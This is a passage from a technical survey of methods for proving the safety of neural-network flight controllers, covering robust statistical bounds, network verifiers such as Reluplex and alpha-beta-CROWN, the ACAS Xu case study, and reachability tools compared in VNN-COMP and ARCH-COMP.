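Distributionally robust versions extend the guarantee in advance to every distribution within a stated distance of the original. In conformal prediction, for example, if no event's probability changes by more than three percentage points between calibration and service, an engineer who wants 95% coverage can use the 98th smallest of 99 calibration errors instead of the 95th.

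Majumdar and colleagues measure the distance between distributions with the KL divergence and allow any new distribution within a limit B. They first bound the collision rate c under the old distribution, then find the highest rate c′ that satisfies

c′ ln(c′/c) + (1 − c′) ln((1 − c′)/(1 − c)) ≤ B.

The ground vehicle was trained among mostly small obstacles and tested among larger ones, a change with B = 0.0819. With 5,000 environments, the robust bound was 19.7%, and the estimated collision rate among the larger obstacles was 8.2%.

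The certified crash rate rises proportionally much more when crashes are rare. With the same B, a rate of 0.03% rises to about 2.4%, or 80 times as much, because a small shift in probability can fall entirely on the conditions that cause crashes. An engineer also has to choose B without knowing the future distribution. Majumdar and colleagues could calculate B because they had designed both distributions.

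This kind of robustness covers only changes in how often the drone meets each condition. If training delays stop at 0.04 s and the real delay can be 0.06 s, the KL divergence is infinite, and no finite B covers the change. A distance such as Wasserstein, which measures how far the conditions themselves move, can include slightly longer delays. But to use it, an engineer needs a limit on how quickly the safety margin changes, which is the same Lipschitz constant that a grid requires.

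Without such a limit, clean trials provide no information about conditions outside their range. Suppose the braking drone now starts braking at 11.52 m. It stops in time under every condition in the training range, so a billion trials from that range would all be clean. But it would still hit the wall if it could decelerate at only 4 m/s². Another policy could behave identically within the range but brake earlier whenever it detected weak brakes. Its trials would be just as clean, so the trials can't be used to tell which policy is safe.

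If a share q of real flights falls outside the tested range, the upper limit on the overall crash rate after N clean trials is about 3/N + q. If q is 1%, no number of clean trials can bring the limit below 1%. More trials from the same range do not reduce q, and estimating q requires data on the conditions drones meet in real flights.

### Carrying uncertainty to a gate by calculation

A different approach replaces most of the sampled flights with a formula for where the drone ends up. Origer, Izzo and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks* for small networks that learn by imitation to steer spacecraft and drones. For the drone, they calculated 10,000 minimum-energy trajectories through a square gate and trained a network with 2,788 weights to reproduce the motor commands. The network's 16 inputs include position, velocity, orientation and rotor speeds.

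The calculation starts from one simulated flight to the gate. A Taylor expansion expresses the drone's later state as a polynomial in small changes to its starting state. Those changes also affect the arrival time, so the group solves for the arrival time as a second polynomial and substitutes it into the first. The result gives the drone's state at an event, here crossing the plane of the gate, directly from its starting state.

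Take a drone without any steering, 4 m from the gate, that approaches at 4 + δ m/s and drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s. It reaches the plane after 4/(4 + δ) seconds, when its sideways position in metres is

2/(4 + δ) = 0.5 × (1 − δ/4 + δ²/16 − …).

For δ = 1 the true value is 0.4 m, and the three terms shown give 0.406 m. The series converges only if δ is between −4 and 4, so its radius of convergence is 4 m/s.

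Origer and colleagues used the Cauchy–Hadamard theorem to estimate such radii for the drone from the size of the coefficients. They also tried 10,000 random changes to each starting value and recorded how large the changes could be while every simulated drone still passed through the gate. These limits were always larger than the estimated radii.

Each radius applies to a change in only one starting value, but a real drone may be off in position, speed and tilt at once. The theorem also requires a series with infinitely many terms, but the drone's expansion stopped at the seventh order, so the radii are approximations. Even inside the true radius, a shortened series has some error, which is about 3 cm for the seventh-order polynomial in the example with δ = 3.

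A more serious limitation is that convergence does not imply safety. Origer and colleagues argue that the radius must be smaller than the largest change the network can handle, because beyond that change the drone misses the event. But the event is crossing an infinite plane, and the gate is a small square in that plane. In the example, a drone with δ = −3.9 is inside the radius and crosses the plane 20 m to the side of the gate. The convergence estimate therefore shows at most that the polynomial describes the simulated flight well. The engineer still has to use the polynomial to check where the drone crosses. Origer and colleagues excluded trajectories that missed the gate from their final analysis.

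The polynomial also converts a distribution of starting states into a mean and spread at the event. *High-order expansion of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations flows* (Izzo, Origer and colleagues, 2025) calculates a 98.1% probability that a drone crosses within 10 cm of a gate's centre when its starting position varies evenly by up to 0.5 m and its velocity by up to 1 m/s. Estimating this probability to within 0.1 percentage points by random sampling would take about 70,000 simulated flights. For a comet landing with a starting uncertainty of 25 m in position and 0.1 kg in mass, the relative velocity at an altitude of 250 m was below 0.23 m/s in 99.76% of cases, which met the requirement of at most 0.5 m/s in 99% of cases.

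Both results depend on the assumed distribution of starting states, as sampled trials do. They also depend on the simulated physics. The method requires a smooth network, and the number of polynomial coefficients grows quickly with the order and the number of uncertain starting values. A fourth-order polynomial in six of these values has 210 coefficients for each output, while a seventh-order polynomial in all 16 would have about 245,000.

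Izzo and colleagues checked their expansions against random simulations and found them accurate enough for these results. They acknowledge that proving this accuracy with full rigor remains an open problem in general. Taylor models might make such a proof possible by adding a guaranteed error bound to each polynomial, but they require more computation.

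## Proofs about the network alone

For a smaller problem, the network's response to a single observation, verification programs can already give rigorous answers. An engineer names a set X of observations and a set Y of forbidden commands, and the program tries to settle whether

f(x) ∉ Y for every x in X,

where f is the policy. X might contain every sensor reading close to one that shows an obstacle straight ahead, and Y the command to fly forward. A proof is a worst-case guarantee over X, but it leaves out the drone's physics, so it does not cover what happens after the command.

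Most of these programs work best on networks of ReLU (rectified linear unit) neurons. Such a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive ("on") or zero if it is not ("off"). A network with two of them is small enough to verify by hand:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x is the drone's distance in metres to the right of its intended line, negative on the left, and y is how much the policy slows the drone, in m/s. The engineer wants to prove that the policy never slows the drone by more than 1.5 m/s within a metre of the line. The property holds because y is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1 in that range, but a program has to establish this from the weights.

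### Exact solvers

Once each neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear formula that linear programming can check quickly. The example has four cases. If only the first neuron is on, y = x, which stays below 1.5 because x is at most 1. If only the second is on, y = −x, which also stays below 1.5. The neurons can be both on or both off only at x = 0, where y = 0. No case reaches 1.5, which proves the property.

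A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, so solvers need ways to skip most of them. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers search for an input in X whose output is in Y, and prove the property by showing that none exists. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an SMT solver that lets a neuron's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, then corrects them.

They demonstrate it on the same two-neuron equations by looking for an x between 0 and 1 that gives a y of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at zero and raises y to 0.5. It then raises h₁ to 0.5 to match, which contradicts the neuron's input of zero, so it raises that input and then x to 0.5 as well. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at zero. All the equations now hold, so Reluplex has found a solution, x = 0.5, without considering separate cases. In the group's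 main experiments, it split the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same neuron five times. After splits on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds on the remaining values often fixed every other neuron as on or off.

Mixed-integer programming is another exact method. It gives each neuron a variable b that must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's weighted sum z lies between l (negative) and u (positive), the constraints

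h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ub, h ≤ z − l(1 − b)

force the output h to equal z when b = 1 and zero when b = 0. An optimisation program then searches over the values of b.

Both methods can be very slow. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete by showing that a network can encode any logic puzzle of a standard type. For example, if A, B and C are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − A − B − C) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can add up n such expressions, and its output can reach n only if some choice of 0s and 1s makes them all equal 1. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve all these puzzles quickly, and no known method does. The result concerns the hardest networks, so a particular policy may be much easier to verify.

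### Bounding the output

A cheaper approach is to calculate an over-approximation, a set that is certain to contain every output the network can produce from X, and compare it with Y. There are three possible outcomes:

- The set does not touch Y. The property is proved.
- The set lies entirely inside Y. Every input in X gives a forbidden command, so the property is false.
- The set partly overlaps Y. This settles nothing, because the network may never produce the outputs in the overlap.

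Marzari and colleagues define a violation in this approach as the set lying inside Y. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a single bad input breaks the property.

The simplest over-approximation uses intervals. In the example, x lies between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This range overlaps the forbidden commands above 1.5. It is too wide because interval arithmetic ignores that both neurons depend on the same x. For y to equal 2, the drone would have to be a metre to the right and a metre to the left at once.

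Splitting X at zero removes the problem. For x between −1 and 0, the first neuron is off and the second outputs at most 1, so y is at most 1. By symmetry, y is also at most 1 in the other half. Since y never reaches 1.5, the property is proved.

Linear bounds keep track of the shared input. Over the whole range from −1 to 1, the first neuron's output never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and the second's never rises above (1 − x)/2. When the program adds these, x cancels:

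y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

This proves the property without a split, but the lines are approximations. At x = 0, they allow y to be as large as 1, although its true value is 0. In a deep network, later layers can make such errors larger.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with splitting, a method called branch-and-bound. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the procedure. The engineer writes the property as a function F that must be positive throughout a box of inputs, here F = 1.5 − y. The verifier then:

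1. calculates a linear function a·x + c that never exceeds F in the box;
2. finds the lowest value of this function, which always occurs at a corner of the box;
3. declares the box safe if that value is positive, and otherwise splits the box and repeats the process on each part.

A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to adjustable slopes in the linear bounds, which the program tunes to tighten the bounds. The β refers to a way of including in the bounds the condition that a neuron is on or off, so that the program can split on neurons as well as inputs. Splitting on neurons matters for camera images because halving the range of every input gives only 32 boxes for five inputs but is impossible for thousands of pixels.

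The method is sound if the bounds are correct. For ReLU networks it can also be complete, because after enough splits every neuron is fixed as on or off and the formula is linear. In practice the verifier often runs out of time first and returns "unknown".

Bounds on separate outputs can be inconclusive even when exact. Suppose a policy scores each action and takes the highest. If the score for "left" lies between 1 and 3 and the score for "forward" between 0 and 2, the ranges overlap, yet "left" might score exactly one point more for every input. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (*Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) divide X into smaller boxes until the ranges separate. A verifier with linear bounds can instead bound the difference between the two scores.

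### Robustness to small input errors

Engineers often choose X to be a small neighbourhood of one observation. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at x if it makes the same decision for every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each input. A proof of this property would rule out attacks like the one that Hickling and colleagues used on depth images, as long as the altered image stayed within δ of one the engineer had checked.

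A policy that chooses between "left" and "right" can't be locally robust everywhere, since it has to switch from one to the other somewhere. For continuous commands, such as a speed or turning rate, the definition allows a small change ε:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε whenever x′ is within δ of x.

Lipschitz robustness covers all pairs of inputs in X with one constant L:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L · |x′ − x|.

The two-neuron network has L = 1, so a position error of 10 cm changes its command by at most 0.1 m/s. A quick way to get an upper bound on L is to multiply the absolute values of the weights along each path through the network, then add up the results. This gives 2 here, twice the true value, and the bound can be far too large for deep networks. This L depends only on the network, while the L in the grid method for whole flights also depends on the physics.

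Katz and colleagues define a similar property over all inputs, called ε-global robustness. They check it by encoding two copies of the network and comparing their outputs. This doubles the number of neurons, and they managed the check only for small networks.

A robust policy can still make wrong decisions. For example, a policy that flies straight ahead whatever it observes is perfectly robust, with L = 0, but will collide with any obstacle in its path.

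### Measuring how much of X is unsafe

Most trained networks break a property somewhere if it covers a wide range of situations, so "false" is not a very informative answer. Corsi and colleagues propose measuring the violation rate, the share of X in which the network breaks the property. One of their example properties is that a robot with an obstacle within 7 cm on its right and free space elsewhere should turn left. Their program, ProVe, labels each box as safe, violating or unsettled, and keeps dividing the unsettled boxes until they reach a minimum size. Counting the boxes that remain unsettled as violations gives an upper limit on the rate.

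Suppose the engineer forbids the two-neuron policy from slowing the drone by more than 0.5 m/s. The policy violates this limit whenever the drone is more than half a metre from its line, so the violation rate is 50%.

Corsi and colleagues describe the violation rate as an overestimate of the probability that the property fails in operation. That is true only if the drone doesn't spend a disproportionate share of its time in the unsafe part of X. A steady crosswind that held the drone 0.7 m off its line would make it break the rule all the time, even though the rate is 50%. The rate is still useful for comparing networks and finding weak regions.

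### ACAS Xu: from a table to 45 networks

The best-known test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers used optimisation to calculate the best advice for each of many encounters and stored the results in a table. The table is more than 2 GB, which is a concern for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it. The 45 networks of an early prototype need less than 3 MB. They learned by imitating the table, not by reinforcement learning.

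Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system selects one of the 45 networks according to its previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and scores five options: no turn, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees a second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees a second. The system chooses the option with the lowest score.

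Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this could not exclude errors between the tested points. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "no turn" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| 2. Similar situation: "no turn" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
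| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: the advice is never "no turn" | 42 each | all proved |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in a given region, such as "strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left | 1 each | all proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": either "no turn" or "weak left" | 1 | violated |

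The group judged the 35 violations of the second property acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The violation of the eighth property was a real disagreement with the table, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining the network. Checking the first property took about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits, a negligible fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible cases per network.

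All ten properties concern single decisions. The third and fourth ensure that the system reacts to an intruder straight ahead, but not that it turns the right way, turns early enough, or keeps turning.

### Collisions in the same system

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined what happens when the networks' advice steers an aircraft. They made the task easy for the system by assuming that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows each turn instantly. They defined a collision as coming within 500 feet (152 m) horizontally at the same altitude.

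They worked backwards from the collisions. To make the number of inputs finite, they rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. The method then has four steps:

1. Divide all collision states into small sets, each with a particular last command.
2. Calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states and keep only the states in which they would have given that command.
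4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which means that set of collisions cannot happen, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, where an encounter begins.

If the search gets back to a valid start, Bak and Tran replay the encounter with the original networks and no rounding.

The first attempt usually found a collision in under a minute, and collisions also occurred with the original networks. In one case, the drone turned as soon as a fast intruder came within range but was too slow to escape. In another, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In a third, the advice changed from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured direction to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles represent the same direction but are very different inputs to the network.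 Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

These collisions do not contradict the 2017 proofs, because a series of individually correct decisions can still lead to a collision. The third and fourth properties rule out "no turn" in certain head-on situations, but a network can satisfy both and still turn towards danger in a tail chase.

Random tests would have revealed some of the problem. Bak and Tran found about one collision in every 88,000 random simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude, but only about seven in 150 million with the altitude difference changing. The tests were also misleading about which speeds are dangerous. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, no drone that collided was flying faster than 138 m/s, but the backward search found a collision at 269 m/s.

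The method also proved in 32 minutes that the system with rounded inputs has no collisions when the drone's speed is limited to 305–366 m/s, which is part of the operating range. This proof has little practical value for drones, since 305 m/s is faster than an airliner cruises. It also covers the rounded system instead of the original networks, and it checks for collisions only once a second. At these speeds, a drone can cross the 305-metre-wide collision zone between two checks. At 294 m/s, just below the proved range, the system using the original networks did have a collision.

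### A single-decision property that would be enough

Some properties of a single decision do guarantee a safe flight. Genin, Papusha and colleagues derived one in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, for a simplified game between two aircraft. The aircraft fly towards each other at equal, constant horizontal speed, and each chooses a vertical acceleration at every step. The intruder tries to hit the other aircraft, which is controlled by a small network with two layers of 16 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning. The network's aircraft can accelerate a third harder than the intruder.

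The group identified the critical states, in which the aircraft can still avoid every possible intruder manoeuvre, but only if it chooses a suitable acceleration now. The property requires the network to choose such an acceleration in every critical state. If it does, the aircraft can still escape at the next step, and the same reasoning applies at every later step, so the aircraft never collides. The ACAS Xu properties do not support this step-by-step argument.

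The network failed the test. Genin and colleagues divided the states into 23.2 million cubes, of which 185,000 could contain critical states. An SMT solver proved the property in only 21,400 of those 185,000, about 12%, and found a counterexample in more than 90% of the others. Some counterexamples may be false alarms, because the group replaced the exact acceleration limits with simpler, stricter ones, but the policy still has no proof of safety.

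In a random sample of encounters, only 9.9% ever entered a critical cube, which Genin and colleagues present as good news. Most random encounters do avoid the weakness, but about 90% of random test flights therefore provide no information about the decisions that matter most, and an intruder trying to collide would not choose its manoeuvres at random.

### The scale of current tools

Since 2020, an annual competition has compared verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. α,β-CROWN won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It won again in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Vibecheck, a new verifier that its developers created in two months using an AI coding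 assistant, came second.

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks. They ranged from small controllers, including one from a quadrotor stability problem, to large image classifiers:

| Benchmark | Weights in a network | Inputs that can vary | Problems | Average time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
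| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to about 150,000 | 18 | 20 minutes |

These figures describe the problems given to the tools, which cannot always solve them. The number of weights is also a poor guide to difficulty. One of the VGGNet-16 problems may let only a single pixel vary, which leaves most neurons fixed on or off, whereas a small network with wide input ranges can require a huge number of splits. The ACAS Xu problems now have a time limit of under two minutes each, while Reluplex needed more than two hours per network on average for the first property.

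The 2026 competition also introduced a format for properties that involve several copies of a network, such as the comparison needed for global robustness. One of the new benchmarks uses this format to check 50 such properties on ACAS Xu networks.

Verifiers can be wrong. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding errors meant they could not strictly guarantee Reluplex's answers. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. It also includes problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any tool that reports a proof for one of them almost certainly has a bug. One entrant, SobolBox, sometimes relies on sampling to report that a property holds, a method its developer describes as unsound. An engineer who wants a proof therefore has to check which method produced the answer. Using a second verifier can provide some protection against bugs.

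For policies that fly from camera images, X is also hard to define. A range of distances and speeds is a box, but no simple formula describes every image that contains an obstacle. Most image benchmarks therefore allow small changes to particular pictures, such as 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel. This can cover slight sensor noise, but not a new obstacle or different lighting.

A benchmark described by Kaulen and colleagues avoids this problem for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. It puts a second network in front of the controller to generate the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. The verifier then considers only four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The proof covers the images that the second network can generate, so it applies to the real aircraft only to the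 extent that those images match what its camera would record.

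## Proofs about the whole flight over a finite time

A proof about the network alone covers only the commands it outputs. Reachability analysis adds a model of the drone's physics and tracks the effects of successive commands up to a chosen time. The reachable set at a given moment contains every state the closed loop could be in, from a given set of starting states. If no reachable set up to the chosen time contains a collision, the policy is safe for that long from all of those starting states, provided the model is correct.

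Exact reachable sets are rarely possible to calculate for a drone, so programs compute over-approximations instead:

1. Begin with a set that contains every possible starting state.
2. Bound the commands that the network can give from anywhere in the set.
3. Bound where the physics can take the drone before the next command, for every state in the set and every command within the bounds.
4. Compare the result with the unsafe states, then return to step 2 with the set at the end of the interval.

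Step 3 has to include the moments between commands, which Bak and Tran's once-a-second checks left out.

A partial overlap between the computed bounds and the unsafe states doesn't show whether the flight is safe, just as with bounds on a network's output. A program can then tighten its bounds or look for a real violation. CORA, a reachability program from the Technical University of Munich, simulates random flights first, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. If a simulated flight violates the property, CORA recomputes that flight using sets of states, because an ordinary simulation is only approximate.

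### Why boxes grow

Suppose a drone is x metres to the side of its line and its policy halves that distance every second. The command is u = −0.5x, so the offset one second later is x + u = 0.5x. If x starts between −1 and 1, the drone is within half a metre of the line after one second and within a millimetre after ten.

A program that bounds the command and the physics separately gets a very different answer. For x between −1 and 1, u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the program bounds x + u between −1.5 and 1.5. As with the two-neuron network, using separate intervals loses the fact that both values depend on the same x. Each further step multiplies the width by 1.5, and after ten steps the box extends 58 m to either side. The bound on the command was exact at every step, so all the growth comes from the lost correlation.

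Linear bounds keep that link here too. Suppose a neural network follows the rule only roughly, with its output between −0.5x − 0.1 and −0.5x + 0.1. The next offset then lies between 0.5x − 0.1 and 0.5x + 0.1. The largest possible offset falls from 1 m to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 m over three steps, then approaches 0.2 m. The calculated set no longer shrinks to zero, but it stays small.

Bounds also become looser when a method ignores correlations between state variables. Suppose a square set of two state variables turns by 45 degrees in each step. The smallest upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide as the original. If the method replaces the set with such a box at every step, the box is 16 times as wide after eight steps, although the true set is back where it began. Specialists call this growth the wrapping effect. It appears whenever one state variable affects another, for example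 when a drone swings about its intended line and a position error turns into speed and back again.

Zonotopes avoid this growth for rotations. A zonotope is a centre c plus any mixture of fixed directions:

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …, with each β between −1 and 1.

The square has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The program rotates the square by rotating these two directions, which adds no area to the set. Real drone physics also bends sets, so the program has to add directions to cover the bending. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can represent curved sets because they allow products of the β values.

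Taylor models, the polynomials with a guaranteed error bound, also keep correlations. Without a delay, the braking drone needs 50/(5 + s) metres to stop if its deceleration is 5 + s. For s between −0.5 and 0.5, a simple Taylor model of this distance is

10 − 2s + [0, 0.112].

The polynomial preserves the dependence on s for later steps, and only the small interval loses information. POLAR and its successor POLAR-Express use this form for both the network and the physics throughout the calculation. CROWN-Reach, a reachability tool built on α,β-CROWN, uses Taylor models for the physics and linear bounds for the network.

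Splitting the starting set also tightens the bounds, as it does for a network alone. Halving each state variable's range cuts the error of a linear approximation to about a quarter, but with six variables it produces 64 parts.

Finally, a program can bound several steps together as one large function of the starting state, without drawing a box after each step. Errors from different steps can then cancel, but the calculation is larger.

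### Intervals for the braking drone

For the drone that starts braking 11.5 m from a wall, intervals are enough. With a deceleration a between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s² and a delay τ between 0 and 0.04 s, the two parts of the stopping distance are

10τ between 0 and 0.4 m, and 50/a between 9.09 and 11.11 m.

The total lies between 9.09 and 11.51 m. The upper end is a centimetre too long, so this calculation cannot prove that the drone stops in time. A more precise method would not help, because the delay and the deceleration vary independently and each appears only once in the formula, which makes the interval exact. The extra centimetre corresponds to the real crash already found in that corner. With a neural network in the loop, an engineer could not tell from the excess distance alone whether the crash was real, and would have to simulate that corner.

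Splitting the range shows how much of it is safe. If the deceleration is at least 4.51 m/s², the drone needs at most 11.49 m to stop. If the deceleration is lower, the drone still needs at most 11.49 m as long as the delay is no longer than 0.038 s. These two cuts prove that 99.95% of the range is safe, so every crash must lie in the one small box that remains. The importance-sampling example relied on the assumption that all crashes lie in such a box.

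### A quadrotor for five seconds

Since 2019, developers of reachability tools have compared them every year on shared problems in the ARCH competition. One problem is a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables: three each for position, velocity, orientation and turning rate. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons adjusts the thrust and the twisting forces ten times a second. The drone starts exactly level and not rotating, with each position coordinate within 0.4 m of zero and each velocity component within 0.4 m/s of zero. The tools have to prove that, from every such start, the drone is at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 m after five seconds, or 50 commands.

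The table compares the 2026 results with those in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). All tools ran on the same hardware.

| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | proved in 30 s | proved in 33 s |
| CROWN-Reach | proved in 58 min | proved in 58 min |
| JuliaReach | no proof | no proof |
| NNV | no proof | did not take part |
| immrax | no result | no result |

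CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 parts and checked them in parallel. JuliaReach found a proof only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of the six uncertain dimensions, and that run took about ten seconds. Covering the original set with boxes of that size would take 10¹² such runs, or more than 300,000 years on one machine.

CORA's proof, computed in half a minute, gives a worst-case guarantee for a complete closed loop, which random flights could not have provided. However, it covers only altitude, so the drone could still drift sideways into an obstacle. The starting set also excludes drones tilted by even one degree. The proof covers only the first five seconds of flight, and the policy could fail to hold its altitude after that. Proofs for unlimited time need other tools, such as Lyapunov functions.

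The benchmark's equations also leave out wind, drag and motor lag, and assume the network receives the exact state without delay. A reachability tool can include wind as one more interval, but this makes the sets larger. If gusts could push the drone in the earlier example by up to 0.3 m each second, the bound on its offset would settle at 0.8 m instead of 0.2 m.

### Problems that remain difficult

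Frequent commands make proofs harder because each pass through the network and the physics adds error. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this is why most tools failed on a pole-balancing cart whose network acts 50 times a second for ten seconds. CORA succeeded only after the organisers' starting ranges were narrowed to 40% of their width. The Delft team's racing network sent 500 commands a second, so a proof covering five seconds of its flight would require 2,500 passes, compared with 50 for the benchmark quadrotor.

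No tool has solved the docking problem, in which a network trained by reinforcement learning steers one spacecraft towards another. The moving craft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on the distance between the two. CORA's simulated approaches looked stable, but the sets of reachable states it calculated grew uncontrollably. JuliaReach found a proof only when the range of starting speeds was halved. The physics is linear and has only four state variables, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved speed limit.

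In a vertical collision-avoidance problem, an aircraft is descending 39 to 41 m above an intruder, 25 seconds before the two would meet. Once a second, one of nine small networks gives its pilot advice such as "do not descend". The aircraft must stay at least 30 m above or below the intruder at each of the next ten seconds. When the simulated pilot always chose the least helpful acceleration that the advice allowed, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft keeps this separation for a descent at 5.9 m/s and found violations at 6.9, 7.8 and 8.7 m/s.

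Some of these violations are unavoidable, because no advice could satisfy the property from every start at the two highest speeds. Levelling off from 7.8 m/s takes 9.2 m of height at the strongest acceleration in the benchmark, a third of gravity, and the aircraft has only 8.8 m to spare from the lowest start. A violation is not a collision, since the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart. The proof at 5.9 m/s does not cover every pilot, because the least helpful choice at one step may lead to better advice later, and so to a safer flight than some other choice.

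### CLIPPER and time steps

All of the competition's proofs for the quadrotor treat time as continuous. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, present a tool called CLIPPER that works on a model with fixed time steps:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + δ · ( F(xₜ) + B·u(xₜ) + ε )

Here x is the state, u the network, F the physics without the command, B a matrix that determines which states the command drives, ε a bounded disturbance and δ the length of the step. The model holds every rate of change constant during a step.

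This simplification can make a proof miss a crash. A drone that brakes from 10 m/s at 5 m/s² stops after 10 m, but the model, with steps of 0.1 s, gives 10.5 m. Overestimating the stopping distance is a safe error. However, the model underestimates the distance covered when a drone accelerates. From rest at 5 m/s², a drone covers 10 m in two seconds, but only 9.5 m in the model, so a proof could place it half a metre short of an obstacle that it would hit.

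On three of the competition's problems, whether the property held depended on how the system was modeled. Several tools had proved in continuous time that two controllers bring a cart on a spring to its target region and that a third keeps a pendulum within its limits. All three properties failed when Akinwande and colleagues simulated the time-stepped versions. The pendulum property also fails in immrax, which uses continuous time but assumes that the network updates its command continuously instead of every 0.05 s.

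CLIPPER represents the whole flight as one graph in which the network and physics at each step feed into the next. It places linear upper and lower bounds on every nonlinear part of the physics. Linear bounds can then pass through the physics in the same way as through the network, which preserves the correlations between steps. CLIPPER first uses a faster method that encloses the possible states in a box after each step. If a check fails, it calculates linear bounds from that step back to the start. It can also split the set of states at any step.

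Akinwande and colleagues tested 12 problems from the competition's 2025 set. Four properties did not hold in the time-stepped model. The table gives the time each tool took to prove the other eight. A dash means the tool found no proof.

| Problem (number of state variables) | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance (6) | 0.5 s | 60 s | 10 s | – |
| Cart on a spring (4) | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 6.1 s | – |
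| Vehicle steering to a target (4) | 79 s | 13 s | – | – |
| Rotating body avoiding certain orientations (6) | 3.5 s | – | 20 s | 2.4 s |
| Robot passing an obstacle, ordinary training (4) | 865 s | 265 s | – | – |
| Robot passing an obstacle, robust training (4) | 106 s | 7.4 s | – | – |
| Quadrotor (12) | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking (4) | – | – | – | – |

CLIPPER proved the most properties, but no tool proved the quadrotor's. CORA's and CROWN-Reach's continuous-time proofs still hold, since they concern a different model. CROWN-Reach needed changes to its source code before it could handle time steps, and with time steps it failed on the car problem that it solves in three seconds in continuous time. A dash in the table can mean either a program error or bounds that were too loose, so the table doesn't show why the tools failed on the quadrotor.

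The wrapping effect probably explains why CORA was faster on the steering and obstacle problems. The reachable sets turn as the vehicle turns, and CLIPPER encloses each one in an axis-aligned box, while CORA uses zonotopes. CLIPPER compensates by splitting more. In two tests with the same number of parts, splitting at later steps as well as at the start made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller.

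CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of these problems. In the steering problem, only 7 of the network's 500 neurons could be either on or off within the first calculated sets. Most of the looseness came from the physics, so faster verifiers that handle only the network would not have helped much.

### Braking by camera

For a policy that flies from images, the loop also has to include the camera. Akinwande and colleagues tried CLIPPER on Cai, Fan and Bak's emergency braking system for cars. As in the taxiway benchmark, a generator network produces the camera image. Its inputs are the distance to the obstacle and four numbers for variation in the scene. A second network turns the image and the speed into a braking force 20 times a second. The car has to stop before it reaches the obstacle.

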